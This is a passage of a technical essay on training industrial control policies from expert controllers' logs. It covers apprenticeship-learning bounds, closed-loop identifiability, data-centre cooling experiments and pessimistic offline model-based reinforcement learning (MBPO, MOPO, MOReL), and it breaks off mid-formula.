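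The proof can also hold when the teacher is poor. Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that it only requires the initial model to be accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones would be enough, and so would bad demonstrations that happen to visit the good parts of the state space. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes learners of this kind as heavily limited by the quality of the teacher's demonstrations. This seems to contradict the footnote, but the reason given is that these learners depend on the information in the data, which is more a matter of coverage than of the teacher's skill.

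### What the bound would require in practice

For a finite number of states |S| and actions |A|, Abbeel and Ng give an explicit number of demonstrations that is enough for the first fact to hold:

N ≥ (4096 |S|³ |A| H⁵ Rmax³ / α³) · ln(32 H² Rmax |S|³ |A| / (δα)).

Here α is the permitted shortfall from the teacher's total reward, and δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. For example, a tiny problem might have ten states, two actions, runs of ten steps and a maximum reward of 1 per step. If α is 1, a tenth of the greatest possible total, and δ is 5%, the first factor is about 8 × 10¹¹ and the logarithm is about 19, so the formula requires about 15 trillion demonstrations. At five minutes per step, collecting them would take about 1.5 billion years. The corresponding limit on the number of failed policies is about 8 trillion.

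These figures shouldn't be read as data requirements, because the formula treats each state separately and requires the probabilities of what happens next to be estimated from scratch for each one. Applied to the server room, with each of its 80 readings reduced to "high" or "low", it would have to cover about 10²⁴ states. The previous section's rock-breaker model worked with 68 minutes of operators' data because an arm's response in one position helps predict its response in nearby positions, a regularity the formula doesn't use.

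The formula is more useful for showing how the data requirement grows. Leaving the logarithm aside, doubling the length of a run multiplies the required data by 32, while doubling the number of states or halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by eight. These are also worst-case rates, but they suggest that short runs and a compact description of the state help more than a slightly larger log.

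### A teacher who steps in later

A log is a fixed set of demonstrations, but on most plants the expert controller is still there and can take over again. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to this situation. Instead of receiving all the demonstrations before learning starts, as in the 2005 algorithm, the learner runs first, and the teacher may then show a better run from the same starting point.

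Their analysis gives three possible outcomes for each round. The learner may do about as well as the teacher. If it doesn't, then either its own run or the teacher's demonstration probably reaches a situation that the learner's model predicts badly. Either way, the model improves, so the number of bad rounds is again limited.

The benefit can be very large when success depends on a rare combination of actions. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a combination lock with 20 two-way switches. A learner on its own might have to try more than a million settings, whereas a single demonstration reveals one that works. A start-up sequence for a large machine is somewhat similar, except that wrong attempts on a lock are harmless. With a teacher, the learner can also assume that an untested action won't work, because the teacher will demonstrate the action if it matters. A learner on its own would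 get stuck if it assumed this. This assumption is a mild form of the pessimism that later methods use to keep policies close to their data.

In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison went on to reduce the number of demonstrations. Their learner explores by itself wherever it can learn efficiently, and reports its predicted reward. The teacher steps in only if this prediction is clearly below what the teacher could achieve. They justify the design by their judgement that demands on a teacher's time matter far more than a learner's bad steps. On an industrial plant the opposite is usually true, because the expert controller runs all day anyway and a single bad step can stop production. A plant engineer would therefore want more demonstrations and less exploration than this method provides.

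### The danger that remains

In the theory, a failure is a policy whose average reward falls clearly short of the teacher's. A policy that wastes a little energy and one that wrecks the compressor each count as one failure. The proof relies on failed policies entering badly modelled states, since this is how the model improves. The method therefore still explores, as a by-product of mistakes, and any single trial may still be unsafe.

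Abbeel and Ng nonetheless consider their method much safer than E3, because exploitation policies "tend to be more benign". They base this on experience and do not prove it. None of the many dozens of such policies they had flown had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth the way the human pilot did before the crash. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) later used a pilot's flights to build a dynamics model and a reward function. Their controller then performed flips, rolls and two other aerobatic manoeuvres on a real radio-controlled helicopter.

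A policy that tries to do well is plausibly gentler on the plant than one that seeks out unfamiliar conditions, but whether it is gentle enough depends on the model. If the log contains no overheating, the model may predict that very low airflow saves energy without causing any harm, and a policy that maximises reward will then choose very low airflow. A blog post on the 2005 work, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, raised the related concern that the method computes an approximate policy in a model that is itself approximate. The theorem allows for both errors, but its guarantee covers only the average reward.

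A guarantee about average reward can still allow a rare disaster. Suppose the teacher earns 100 on every run, while a new policy earns 100 on 99 runs out of 100 and destroys the equipment at the start of the other, earning 0. The new policy's average is 99. If the permitted shortfall is 1, it meets the guarantee, although no plant manager would accept it. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) aim for no constraint violations at any point during learning, which is closer to what a plant needs. They use logged data to train a model of how actions affect the safety-critical readings, so that they can check the policy's actions from the first moment of operation.

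The algorithm accepts a policy because it has done well in repeated runs on the real system, so the model doesn't guarantee the final policy's quality either. The theory only limits how many policies are rejected before one is accepted. The guarantee doesn't apply to a plant that can't tolerate the test runs.

Safety during training is therefore separate from safety after deployment. Training inside a model, or on a fixed log, poses no direct risk to the plant. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) describes a pretraining phase that doesn't involve the real process, in which a conventional controller guides the learner away from unsafe exploration. But the finished policy must eventually control the real plant. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) studies a heat-producing polymerisation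 reactor, using training data from simple feedback controllers with randomly varied tunings. Policies learned from these data had persistent offsets and performed worse near the setpoint, so an extra step corrects their actions during operation.

In many projects, learning also continues after deployment. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller for the acidity of an open photobioreactor, a tank for growing microorganisms with light. It was pretrained on runs of a PID controller and then updated daily on the real reactor, where it tracked its target better with less control effort. They report a similar sequence for an industrial distillation column, with pretraining on records of manual operation. Pretraining avoids the worst of the early exploration on the plant, but some trial and error still takes place there.

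### Counting violations

Counting constraint violations in experiments with and without prior data would show how much the data improve safety. Braniff and Tian provide a partial test on a simulated system of four connected water tanks fed by two pumps. From some starting points, all the standard algorithms could drive the system to infeasible states during training. One of them, PPO, is missing from the results for this reason. A learner that started from a controller based on a simple linear model, the kind engineers can fit to process data, never had this problem.

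Braniff and Tian don't report how many runs were infeasible. Their method both starts from a sensible controller and leaves out the random exploration that the standard algorithms use, so we can't tell from the result how much each change contributed.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, counted how often a learning controller let a simulated data centre overheat. The controller adjusted the temperature and flow of the cooling air every 15 minutes, and the air in the server hall had to stay below 32°C. When it learned from scratch, with only a penalty in the reward to discourage overheating, it could break the limit 1,000 times or more in the first 50 days, over a fifth of all control periods. Some violations exceeded the limit by more than 15°C, even when the target temperature was 21°C.

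They then pretrained one group of learners to imitate the old controller's logs and compared it with a group that had no pretraining. The pretrained learners' rewards levelled off after about 50 days, compared with about 400 for the others. The pretrained learners also had fewer violations, but Wang and colleagues show this only in a graph, without totals. Imitation alone was not enough, because in a later 50-day comparison, learners with only the penalty still accumulated about 500 violations, even though they too had apparently been pretrained this way.

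The number fell to five when the same logs served a second purpose. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple heat-balance equation to them and used it to predict the temperature that each proposed action would cause. If the prediction was above the limit, the system substituted the closest action that would keep the temperature within it. They repeated the test with server loads recorded at a real data centre:

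| Controller | Violations in training | Upper quartile of excess temperature | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | not applicable | not applicable | 110.7 kW |
| Learner with penalty only | 3,446 | 7.1°C | 79.5 kW |
| Learner with heat-balance check | 42 | 1.3°C | 81.3 kW |
| Same, assuming the steepest load rise on record | 18 | 0.7°C | 82.2 kW |

The strictest check prevented more than 99% of the violations and reduced the energy saving only from 28% to 26%. Still, 18 violations remained, and Wang and colleagues doubt that software alone can guarantee zero, because the server load is partly random. They suggest a standby cooling unit as a last line of defence.

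This is good evidence that an old controller's data can make learning on a plant much less harmful, at least in simulation. It is weaker evidence for moving the trial and error into a model, because the learner still practised on the simulated data centre and the model only checked its actions.

The kind of model also mattered a lot. Wang and colleagues first tried an LSTM, the recurrent network that the grinding-circuit project used. Its average error was below 0.5°C when they trained it on random actions, including unsafe ones. But when they trained it only on the old controller's logs, which contained no overheating, it made large errors on test data that included overheating.

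## What can a well-behaved controller's logs not reveal?

Wang and colleagues' LSTM failed because its logs lacked coverage, and a few unusually hot days in them might have fixed this. But even within the range the logs cover, if the controller always takes the same action in the same state, no amount of data can separate the effect of the action from what the plant would have done anyway. Control engineers worked out this limit in the 1970s, along with the kinds of variation that remove it.

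### One reading and one action

A tank with a heater is enough to show the problem. Let x be the tank's temperature, measured as the difference from its target, and let u be the adjustment to the heater. At each step,

x′ = ax + bu + noise.

The number a is the fraction of a deviation that would remain after one step without control, and b is the effect of one unit of heating. The expert controller is the simplest kind of feedback, u = −kx, which turns the heater down in proportion when the tank is too warm. Substituting this into the first equation gives

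x′ = (a − bk)x + noise.

The action no longer appears in the equation. The log shows how fast deviations shrink under this controller, which determines a − bk, but it contains no further information about a or b.

Suppose the true values are a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and the controller uses k = 0.4, so a − bk is 0.7. A model with a = 1.1 and b = 1.0 also gives 0.7, as does one with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, in which turning up the heater cools the tank. Adding any amount γ to b and 0.4γ to a leaves a − bk unchanged. All of these models make identical predictions for every step in the log, including any part the engineer holds back for validation.

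The models' predictions differ as soon as the controller changes. The table shows the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step. It lists each model's prediction, then the fraction that would remain on the real tank if an engineer chose the best gain according to that model. If the goal is to remove deviations as fast as possible, that gain is a/b.

| Model | Predicted at k = 0.4 | Predicted at k = 1 | Gain the model rates best | Real result of that gain |
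|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: a = 0.9, b = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| a = 1.1, b = 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| a = 0.5, b = −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.4 |

With a gain of 1, the real tank would keep 40% of a deviation at each step. The model with b = 1.0 overestimates how fast deviations would shrink, but the gain chosen from it would still improve on the expert controller. The model with the wrong sign predicts that deviations would not shrink with a gain of 1, and the gain chosen from it would heat the tank when it is too warm. On the real tank, a deviation of one degree would grow to about 29 degrees in ten steps.

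Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, used this same plant to explain the problem and pointed out that knowing the controller's gain doesn't help. They also warned against methods that correlate action and reading but ignore which came first. In the tank's log, x always equals −2.5u, so such a method would recover the inverse of the controller rather than the effect of the heater.

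A fitting program will still return an answer. Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) point out in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* that an algorithm in this situation picks one of the many systems that fit, often with no indication that there are others. The choice can depend on a default setting. Many programs choose small coefficients when the data don't determine them, and for the tank the smallest coefficients that fit are a = 0.60 and b = −0.24. Whenever k and a − bk are both positive, this default would make the estimate of b negative, which is the wrong sign for a heater, whatever the true value of b.

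Logs from a second gain solve the problem. If the controller had also run for a while with k = 0.8, the log would show that 50% of a deviation remained at each step during that time. The two periods give

a − 0.4b = 0.7 and a − 0.8b = 0.5.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4b = 0.2, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. Pelckmans (2010) shows for the general case, in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, that the solution is unique whenever the two gains differ.

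In practice, the gains have to differ by enough to stand out from the noise. After 1,000 steps with each gain, the standard error of b is about 0.09 by the usual formula for a fitted slope, which is small enough to be confident of b's sign. If the second gain were 0.44 instead of 0.8, the standard error would be about 0.8, larger than b itself. Logs from a loop that engineers have retuned slightly every few years may therefore tell us very little about b in practice, even though they determine it in theory.

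### When feedback data are enough

The plant's response can sometimes be identified from data recorded under feedback. In *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for this in a single loop with a fixed, linear controller and no outside signal. The review by Gustavsson and colleagues then set out what engineers can do when those conditions don't hold.

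One remedy is to add a signal that doesn't depend on the plant's readings. Setpoint changes are one such signal, because they make the controller act for a reason other than a disturbance. Gustavsson and colleagues show that the data are enough to identify a linear plant, whatever the feedback, if there are as many independent signals of this kind as there are actions and each signal varies enough.

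If there is no outside signal, engineers can switch between controllers instead. They need at least 1 + (number of actions)/(number of measured responses) different controllers. Two can be enough for a plant with as many responses as actions, such as the tank. A plant with six actions and two responses needs at least four.

A delay can also help. Suppose that the heater takes an extra step to affect the tank:

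xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + 0.5uₜ₋₁ + noise.

With uₜ₋₁ = −0.4xₜ₋₁, this becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ − 0.2xₜ₋₁ + noise.

The coefficient of the latest reading now reflects the plant's own behaviour, and the coefficient of the previous reading reflects the heater's effect. Dividing −0.2 by −0.4 gives b = 0.5.

A controller with a memory has a similar effect, because its action is no longer a fixed multiple of the current reading. For a single loop with no special cancellations, the condition that Gustavsson and colleagues give comes down to

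max(n_F − n_B, n_G + d − n_A) ≥ 0.

Here the model uses the last n_A readings and n_B actions, and d is the plant's delay beyond the usual one step. The controller uses the current reading, n_G past readings and n_F of its own past actions. For the tank without extra delay, both terms are −1 and the condition fails. The second term becomes 0 if the tank has one step of extra delay or if the controller also uses the previous reading.

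Most plants use PID control or something more complicated. A digital PID controller computes each action from its previous action and the last three readings, which gives n_F = 1 and n_G = 2. That is enough for the tank's simple model, but engineers usually give a learned model more memory to make up for missing sensors. For a linear model with 12 past values of each signal, as many as Quintanilla and colleagues gave their mill network, the condition would require a delay of at least ten extra steps. The PID controller's action can be calculated from such a model's other inputs, so training on the logs can't separate the action's effect from theirs.

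Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009), in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, extend this kind of result to plants with several inputs and outputs. They prove that a sufficiently complex controller makes outside signals unnecessary, and that a controller too simple for the chosen model leaves the identified model ambiguous. They add that relying on noise alone may take a great deal of data. Their theorem assumes that the model can represent the true plant.

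Nonlinear controllers, such as fuzzy expert systems, look more promising if the plant is known to be linear. Gustavsson and colleagues mention an early result that a linear plant can be identified under nonlinear feedback. This makes sense, since a controller that reacts more strongly to large deviations is in effect switching gains. The advantage disappears if the plant may be nonlinear too. If the model has the form x′ = f(x) + bu and f can be any function, then for any fixed rule that sets u from x alone, a change in f can cancel any change in b. A neural network can represent almost any f, which makes it attractive for a complicated plant but also more dependent on variation in the actions.

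All of these conditions depend on facts about the plant that the engineer has to know beforehand. For example, the calculation with the delay would no longer work if the tank's model allowed the heater to have both an immediate and a delayed effect. Gustavsson and colleagues show that under fixed linear feedback, a more complicated plant can produce exactly the same relation between actions and readings, so the engineer can't use the log to check afterwards whether the data identified the plant.

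### How much a small disturbance helps

In *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, Shardt and Huang measured how much a single setpoint change helps in estimating a model from closed-loop data. They simulated a heated tank that starts responding to its heater after a 30-second delay and has a time constant of 200 seconds, the time it then takes to complete about 63% of its response. Feedback controllers ran the tank for 5,000 seconds, and Shardt and Huang estimated the time constant from the data. They repeated this 100 times for each of several sampling rates, with and without one setpoint step halfway through.

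The estimates had a standard deviation of about 90 seconds without the step and 5.5 seconds with it. Shardt and Huang discarded estimates above 400 seconds, which occurred only in the runs without a step, so the difference was larger before this exclusion.

The sampling rate also mattered. Without the setpoint change, the estimates were accurate only when the readings were at most 30 seconds apart, which was the length of the delay. Averaging archived plant data over five minutes, as the grinding-circuit project in the second section did, removes noise but also hides any shorter delay that could have helped to separate cause from effect.

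Small random changes to the action work too, if engineers make them for long enough. Suppose the tank's controller uses u = −0.4x + v, where v is random. The standard error of b after N steps is the ratio of the noise's size to v's size, divided by √N. If v is half as large as the noise, a standard error of 0.05 takes 1,600 steps, or less than six days at five minutes per step. If v is a tenth as large as the noise, it takes 40,000 steps, or about 139 days. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) gives the same square-root rate for much more general linear systems, but also describes plants where the data requirement can grow exponentially with the number of state variables because the actions reach parts of the state only indirectly.

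Random changes can also be too quick to be informative. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) explains that if a controller picks a new random action of fixed size at ever shorter intervals, the plant responds only to the average. More samples don't restore the lost information. A room that takes minutes to warm up will hardly react to a valve that jumps at random every second.

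Engineers can do this without switching off the existing controller. Gustavsson and colleagues compared two experiments on a loaded supertanker in the Indian Ocean. In one, the rudder moved without feedback for 78 minutes. In the other, a proportional controller steered the ship for 59 minutes while the researchers added a disturbance to the rudder. The two models were similarly accurate, although the variance of the ship's heading was only a quarter as large with the controller on.

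They also give a rule of thumb for plants whose output must stay within limits. Engineers should first use feedback to reduce the output's variation as far as possible, which an expert controller already does, and then add a random signal until the variation reaches the permitted level.

### Three models of a Google server floor

The Google experiment by Lazic and colleagues shows how much the source of the data matters on a working plant. The goal was to keep the cold-aisle temperature and air pressure on a server floor at their setpoints while using as little fan power and chilled water as possible. An MPC controller set all the fan speeds and valve openings for the floor's many dozens of cooling units every 30 seconds, using a linear model with two and a half minutes of memory.

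Lazic and colleagues trained this model on three different data sets:

- **Exploration:** three hours in which every fan and valve followed its own random walk within safe limits.
- **PID logs:** one week of normal operation under the existing controllers, with 56 times as much data.
- **Greedy control:** three hours in which the controller always took the action that looked best in its latest model, within the same kind of safe limits.

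The rule for the random walk was

u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v)), with v drawn uniformly from −Δ to Δ.

The bounds u_min and u_max keep the fan or valve in a safe range, and Δ limits how far it can move in one step, since large jumps can wear out the hardware. A random walk also suits a slow plant because each setting stays close to the previous one, which gives the temperatures time to respond. Lazic and colleagues considered the old logs too poor to train on, but the logs were still useful for identifying safe settings.

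Each model then controlled the floor for about one day. All three kept temperature and pressure near their targets most of the time, but the model from the PID logs had the largest steady-state error. To compare costs fairly, Lazic and colleagues counted only the readings where temperature was within 0.25°C of its setpoint and pressure was similarly close. They also separated the results by the two main disturbances, the temperature of the incoming water and the server load:

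| Incoming water and server load | Exploration | PID logs | Greedy control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C, load up to 70% | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Above 20.5°C, load up to 70% | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Up to 20.5°C, load above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Above 20.5°C, load above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All conditions | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |
| Share of readings near target | 85.8% | 77.2% | 87.9% |

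The controller using the model from three hours of exploration had the lowest objective value in every condition, where lower is better. With the model from the PID logs, the objective value was 7% higher overall and the controller was on target less often. Lazic and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model may have learned the fixed offset that the PID loops kept between the temperatures of the leaving air and incoming water, rather than the valve's effect. It may also have learned to predict no change, because the readings barely moved.

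Still, the model from the PID logs controlled a real server floor for a day, and it cost 16% less than the model from greedy data. The theory explains why old logs can be poor, but it doesn't imply that they are useless. On a real floor, server loads change and supervisory software occasionally adjusts the units, which adds some variation. Frequent replanning also corrects many of a model's mistakes before they build up. Zhan and colleagues' 2025 system, which learned from PID logs and had physical knowledge built into its model, is further evidence that such logs can be enough.

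The poor result for greedy control is more surprising, since its data covered a wider range of actions than the PID logs. The tank shows how this can happen. Suppose a greedy controller's model has a = 1.1 and b = 1.0, and at each step the controller minimises the predicted value of (x′)² + 1.75u², a compromise between temperature error and heating effort. The best gain under this model is 0.4. With that gain, 70% of each deviation remains after one step, exactly as the model predicts, so the new data do not reveal the model's error. The best gain for the true values is 0.225, so the controller will keep acting almost twice as strongly as it should.

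*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) describes the same problem for a broad class of linear systems. Running a nearly optimal controller can remove the information needed to find the optimal one, and adding a random probing signal restores it. This matters for any plan to deploy a learned policy and then retrain on the data it generates. However, the server floor comparison isn't a fair hour-for-hour test of greedy data against PID logs, because the PID logs covered a whole week.

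Lazic and colleagues also compared MPC using the exploration model with the PID loops, giving the MPC controller the loops' temperature offset as its target. Cost averaged 116.7 over one day of MPC and 142.2 over a week of PID control. The PID loops tracked the temperature target more closely, and they were cheaper when the water was cool and the load was low (95.3 against 106.4). MPC was cheaper in the other three conditions, especially with warm water and a high load (128.7 against 187.8).

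The cost advantage was smaller. The MPC controller cost 94% as much as the PID loops when it pursued their target, and 90.7% as much when it controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly. Lazic and colleagues therefore estimate that it could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs. They didn't compare the model from the PID logs with the PID loops, so we can't know from this experiment whether the logs alone would have been enough to beat the controller that produced them.

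The results are uncertain because each model was tested for only one day, on a different day, and nobody could hold the water temperature or the server load constant. A reviewer of the paper by Lazic and colleagues noticed that the water was warmer during the greedy test. Breaking the results down by condition accounts for most of these differences. Weighting the four conditions equally gives average costs of about 114, 122 and 143, which is nearly the same result. But the analysis also assigns each group of sensors to its nearest cooling unit and ignores the delay between an action and its effect. The 18–31% gap between exploration and greedy control is probably too large for such details to explain. The gap between exploration and the PID logs, which shrinks to 3% in the hardest condition, could partly be due to chance.

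### Failures that never happened

Randomly varying the actions within safe limits shows what they do in normal operation, but neither that data nor a good expert controller's logs show what happens beyond those limits.

The better the expert controller is, the less its log contains about the failures it prevents. Suppose the noise in the tank example has a standard deviation of one degree and something breaks when the tank is seven degrees too warm. With k = 0.4, the temperature has a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees, so the limit is five standard deviations away. If the noise is normally distributed, the temperature will exceed the limit in only one step in 3.5 million. At five minutes per step, that is one reading in 33 years. With the better gain of 0.8, it would be one reading in about 14,000 years.

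Real disturbances are less well behaved than this, and real plants fail more often. When a plant starts to fail, operators take over or a protective system shuts the equipment down, so the log seldom contains the rest of the failure. Data cleaning, such as the filter that Quintanilla and colleagues applied to their mill data, can remove the part that was logged.

There is little direct evidence on how much this gap harms learned controllers on working plants. Lazic and colleagues mention it only in footnotes, where they write that the PID loops stayed in too narrow a range to support accurate predictions outside it, and that a system in long-term use might need further exploration to cope with rare conditions. The clearest test so far, by Wang and colleagues, used a simulated data centre.

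For linear plants, Ulusarslan and colleagues show exactly which parts of the dynamics a limited experiment can identify. From a given starting state, the actions can move the plant only within a certain part of its state space, which they call the visible subspace. If the actions vary enough, the data completely determine the dynamics inside this subspace. The data place no restrictions on the dynamics outside it. For example, if an experiment reaches only a seven-dimensional part of a system with ten state variables, 30 of the model's coefficients could have any value without changing the fit.

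The positive half of this result is that a plant model can be reliable for the conditions the log covers without being right about everything. But the result relies on linearity, which lets a small movement in one direction reveal the effect of a larger one. If a boiler starts to behave differently above a certain pressure, data from below that pressure won't show the change. For real equipment, the log therefore reveals the effect of moving in a given direction only within the range it recorded.

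Engineers can search archived plant data for the most informative parts. *Hierarchical Multilabel Segmentation for System Identification Using Historical Data* describes plant histories as scattered stretches of informative data among long periods with little variation, slow disturbances and interruptions. It proposes using machine learning to find the informative stretches, because step tests take time and may not be worth their cost. Start-ups, manual interventions and changes of product are good places to look. The search may turn up past failures that the plant survived, but it cannot supply data on failures that never occurred.

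### What the operators knew

Manual interventions supply the variation that a steady controller lacks, but operators often base them on information that the log omits.

*Use and Abuse of Regression* (Box, 1966) gives the classic example. In a chemical process, operators raise the pressure whenever they see frothing, because higher pressure reduces it. An unmeasured impurity causes the frothing and also lowers the yield. In the records, high pressure therefore goes with low yield, even if pressure has no effect on yield. Someone can use this pattern to predict the yield as long as the operators keep their habits, but lowering the pressure to raise the yield will cause more frothing with no benefit.

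The tank shows how badly this can mislead a dynamics model. Suppose that a disturbance z is about to warm the tank by z degrees. The operators hear it coming, but no sensor records it:

x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u + z + noise.

They follow the old rule and also turn the heater down by z, so u = −0.4x − z. This cancels half of the disturbance. An engineer who has only x and u can rearrange the operators' rule to get z = −u − 0.4x, and putting that into the first equation gives

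x′ = 0.5x − 0.5u + noise.

This is the wrong-sign model from the start of the section. Under the steady controller, it was one of many models that fitted equally well, but now it fits the log better than the true values of a and b do. In the data, the tank tends to get warmer after the operators turn the heater down, because they turn it down when something else is about to warm the tank. More data would make the engineer more confident in the wrong model.

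The log in this example has plenty of excitation in the usual sense, since the action varies even when the temperature doesn't. But whatever makes the action vary also causes the change that follows. Learning the plant's response instead of copying the operators doesn't solve this problem, because the log still lacks information the operators acted on. The first section argued that an operator's mistakes don't make a dynamics model wrong, but that holds only if the log includes the operator's reasons for acting, or if those reasons have no other effect on the plant.

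The best remedy is to record whatever the operators react to, for which a microphone or a note in the shift log may be enough. Where that isn't possible, engineers can add random changes to the action, but they should log these separately. If the random changes to the tank's heater were as large as z, an ordinary fit to x and u would still estimate the heater's effect as zero. A fit to the random changes alone would give the correct value of 0.5, because they are independent of z.

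PID loops mostly avoid this problem because they act only on sensor readings, which the archive usually contains. But a coarse log can reintroduce it. If a loop adjusts a valve every second and the archive keeps five-minute averages, much of the valve's recorded movement is a response to disturbances within the same five minutes. Earlier readings don't show those disturbances, so the model lacks the information that prompted the movement, just as it does when an operator acts on something they heard.

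## How is a policy kept from exploiting the model's errors?

A dynamics model fitted to an expert controller's logs is likely to be wrong about actions the expert rarely took. Training a policy in the model favours any action that scores well, even if it does so only because the model overestimates how well it works. *Model exploitation* happens when a policy scores well in the model because of such errors but does badly on the plant. The main defence is *pessimism*, which lowers the predicted reward or stops the rollout where the model is uncertain or lacks data.

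### Why optimisation finds the optimistic errors

Suppose a controller can choose among 100 actions, each with a true value of 10. Ninety are common in the log, so the model's estimates of their values have a standard error of 0.5. The other ten are rare, and their estimates have a standard error of 4. The errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, so the estimates aren't biased towards any action. But an algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate will pick a rare one about 99% of the time, and the estimate for the chosen action will average about 16. Underestimates don't offset this, because the algorithm doesn't pick the actions the model undervalues.

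The choice does no harm in this example because every action has the same value. On a real plant, the expert may have avoided an action because it is harmful, and choosing that action would then cause damage.

Training repeats this selection many times, and each change to the policy can take the rollouts further from the logged states. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, show the effect on simulated walking and hopping robots. They trained policies in models learned from logs, without pessimism, and regularly tested them on the simulated robots. The policies improved at first, but on three of the four robots performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of training. An engineer who can't test the policy on the plant wouldn't see such a drop, because the score in the model may keep rising.

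### Short rollouts from logged states

One way to limit how much a policy exploits the model's errors is to keep rollouts short. MBPO, the method in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), starts each rollout from a recorded state, runs the model for k steps under the current policy, and trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated transitions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as trusting the model only over short windows around states the system has already visited.

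The theory behind MBPO limits the gap between a policy's predicted and real reward. The part of the limit that comes from the model's errors is

2 r_max k ε / (1 − γ),

where ε is the model's error per step, r_max the largest reward and γ the discount factor. With the server room's discount factor of 0.99, a largest reward of 1 and an ε of 0.001, this comes to 1 for rollouts of five steps and 20 for rollouts of 100 steps, out of a possible total of 100. Other parts of the limit depend on how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and these shrink as rollouts get longer. If the model is accurate enough, the best length is therefore more than zero.

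A short rollout still needs an estimate of what happens after it ends. This comes from a learned value function Q, which gives the training target

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏQ(sₖ, aₖ).

With five-step rollouts, the value function Q has a weight of 0.95, so the estimated return depends almost entirely on Q, and value functions tend to overestimate actions missing from the log. Short rollouts also can't prevent a policy from choosing a badly modelled action at the first step.

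### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, deal with this by changing the reward. They replace r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ is the weight of the penalty. For example, suppose that the model predicts a reward of 10 for action A, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 14 for action B, with an uncertainty of 4. Without a penalty, the policy learns to choose B. With λ = 2, A is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and B is worth 14 − 8 = 6, so the policy learns to choose A. The ranking changes when λ exceeds about 1.14.

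The penalty has a theoretical justification. Let V(s) be the policy's real value from state s onwards. If the model predicts the wrong next state, the prediction of the total reward is off by the difference between V at the predicted state and V at the real one. Yu and colleagues call the average difference G(s, a) and show that

predicted value − real value = γ × (discounted sum of G over the rollout in the model).

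If λu is at least as large as γ|G| for every state and action, the penalty is at least as large as anything the policy could gain from the model's errors. The penalised score is then a lower limit on the policy's real value, so an algorithm can safely maximise it. The resulting policy's real value is at least that of any other policy minus twice the other policy's total penalty in the model. The algorithm may therefore miss a policy that is better by 10 if that policy's penalties add up to 5 or more.

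In practice, nobody knows the model's true error, and the theory prescribes a very high weight, λ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, λ would be 99. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probabilities would then cancel almost all the reward for a perfect step.

Yu and colleagues therefore train an ensemble, a group of networks fitted separately to the same log. Each network predicts the next state and a standard deviation for that prediction, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. Yu and colleagues set λ by hand and acknowledge that this u has no theoretical guarantee.

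A predicted standard deviation partly reflects random noise in the process, which more data wouldn't remove. Many later methods instead use the disagreement between the networks, which is meant to measure only the uncertainty caused by a lack of data, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains.

### Ending rollouts in unknown regions

Kidambi and colleagues use disagreement to divide all state-action pairs into known and unknown. They calculate the largest distance between any two networks' predictions,

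disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖,

and call the pair unknown if this exceeds a threshold. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, the model moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every step.

In the theoretical version, κ is the largest possible reward. If that reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, entering HALT gives a discounted return of −100, the same as the worst possible run. This removes the incentive to leave the well-modelled set, because the policy no longer receives any reward that the model predicts outside it.

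MOPO's penalty is more flexible than MOReL's HALT rule. Yu and colleagues point out that the penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, whereas HALT ends the rollout at the first risky action. But in an early comparison by Kidambi and colleagues, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37 across 12 data sets from simulated robots, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. During training, the policy's score in MOReL's pessimistic model never rose far above its real score.

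Pessimism can prevent the algorithm from finding the best policy, and the theory shows how much this might cost. With perfect optimisation and unlimited data, MOReL's policy falls short of the best one by at most

2R_max/(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ],

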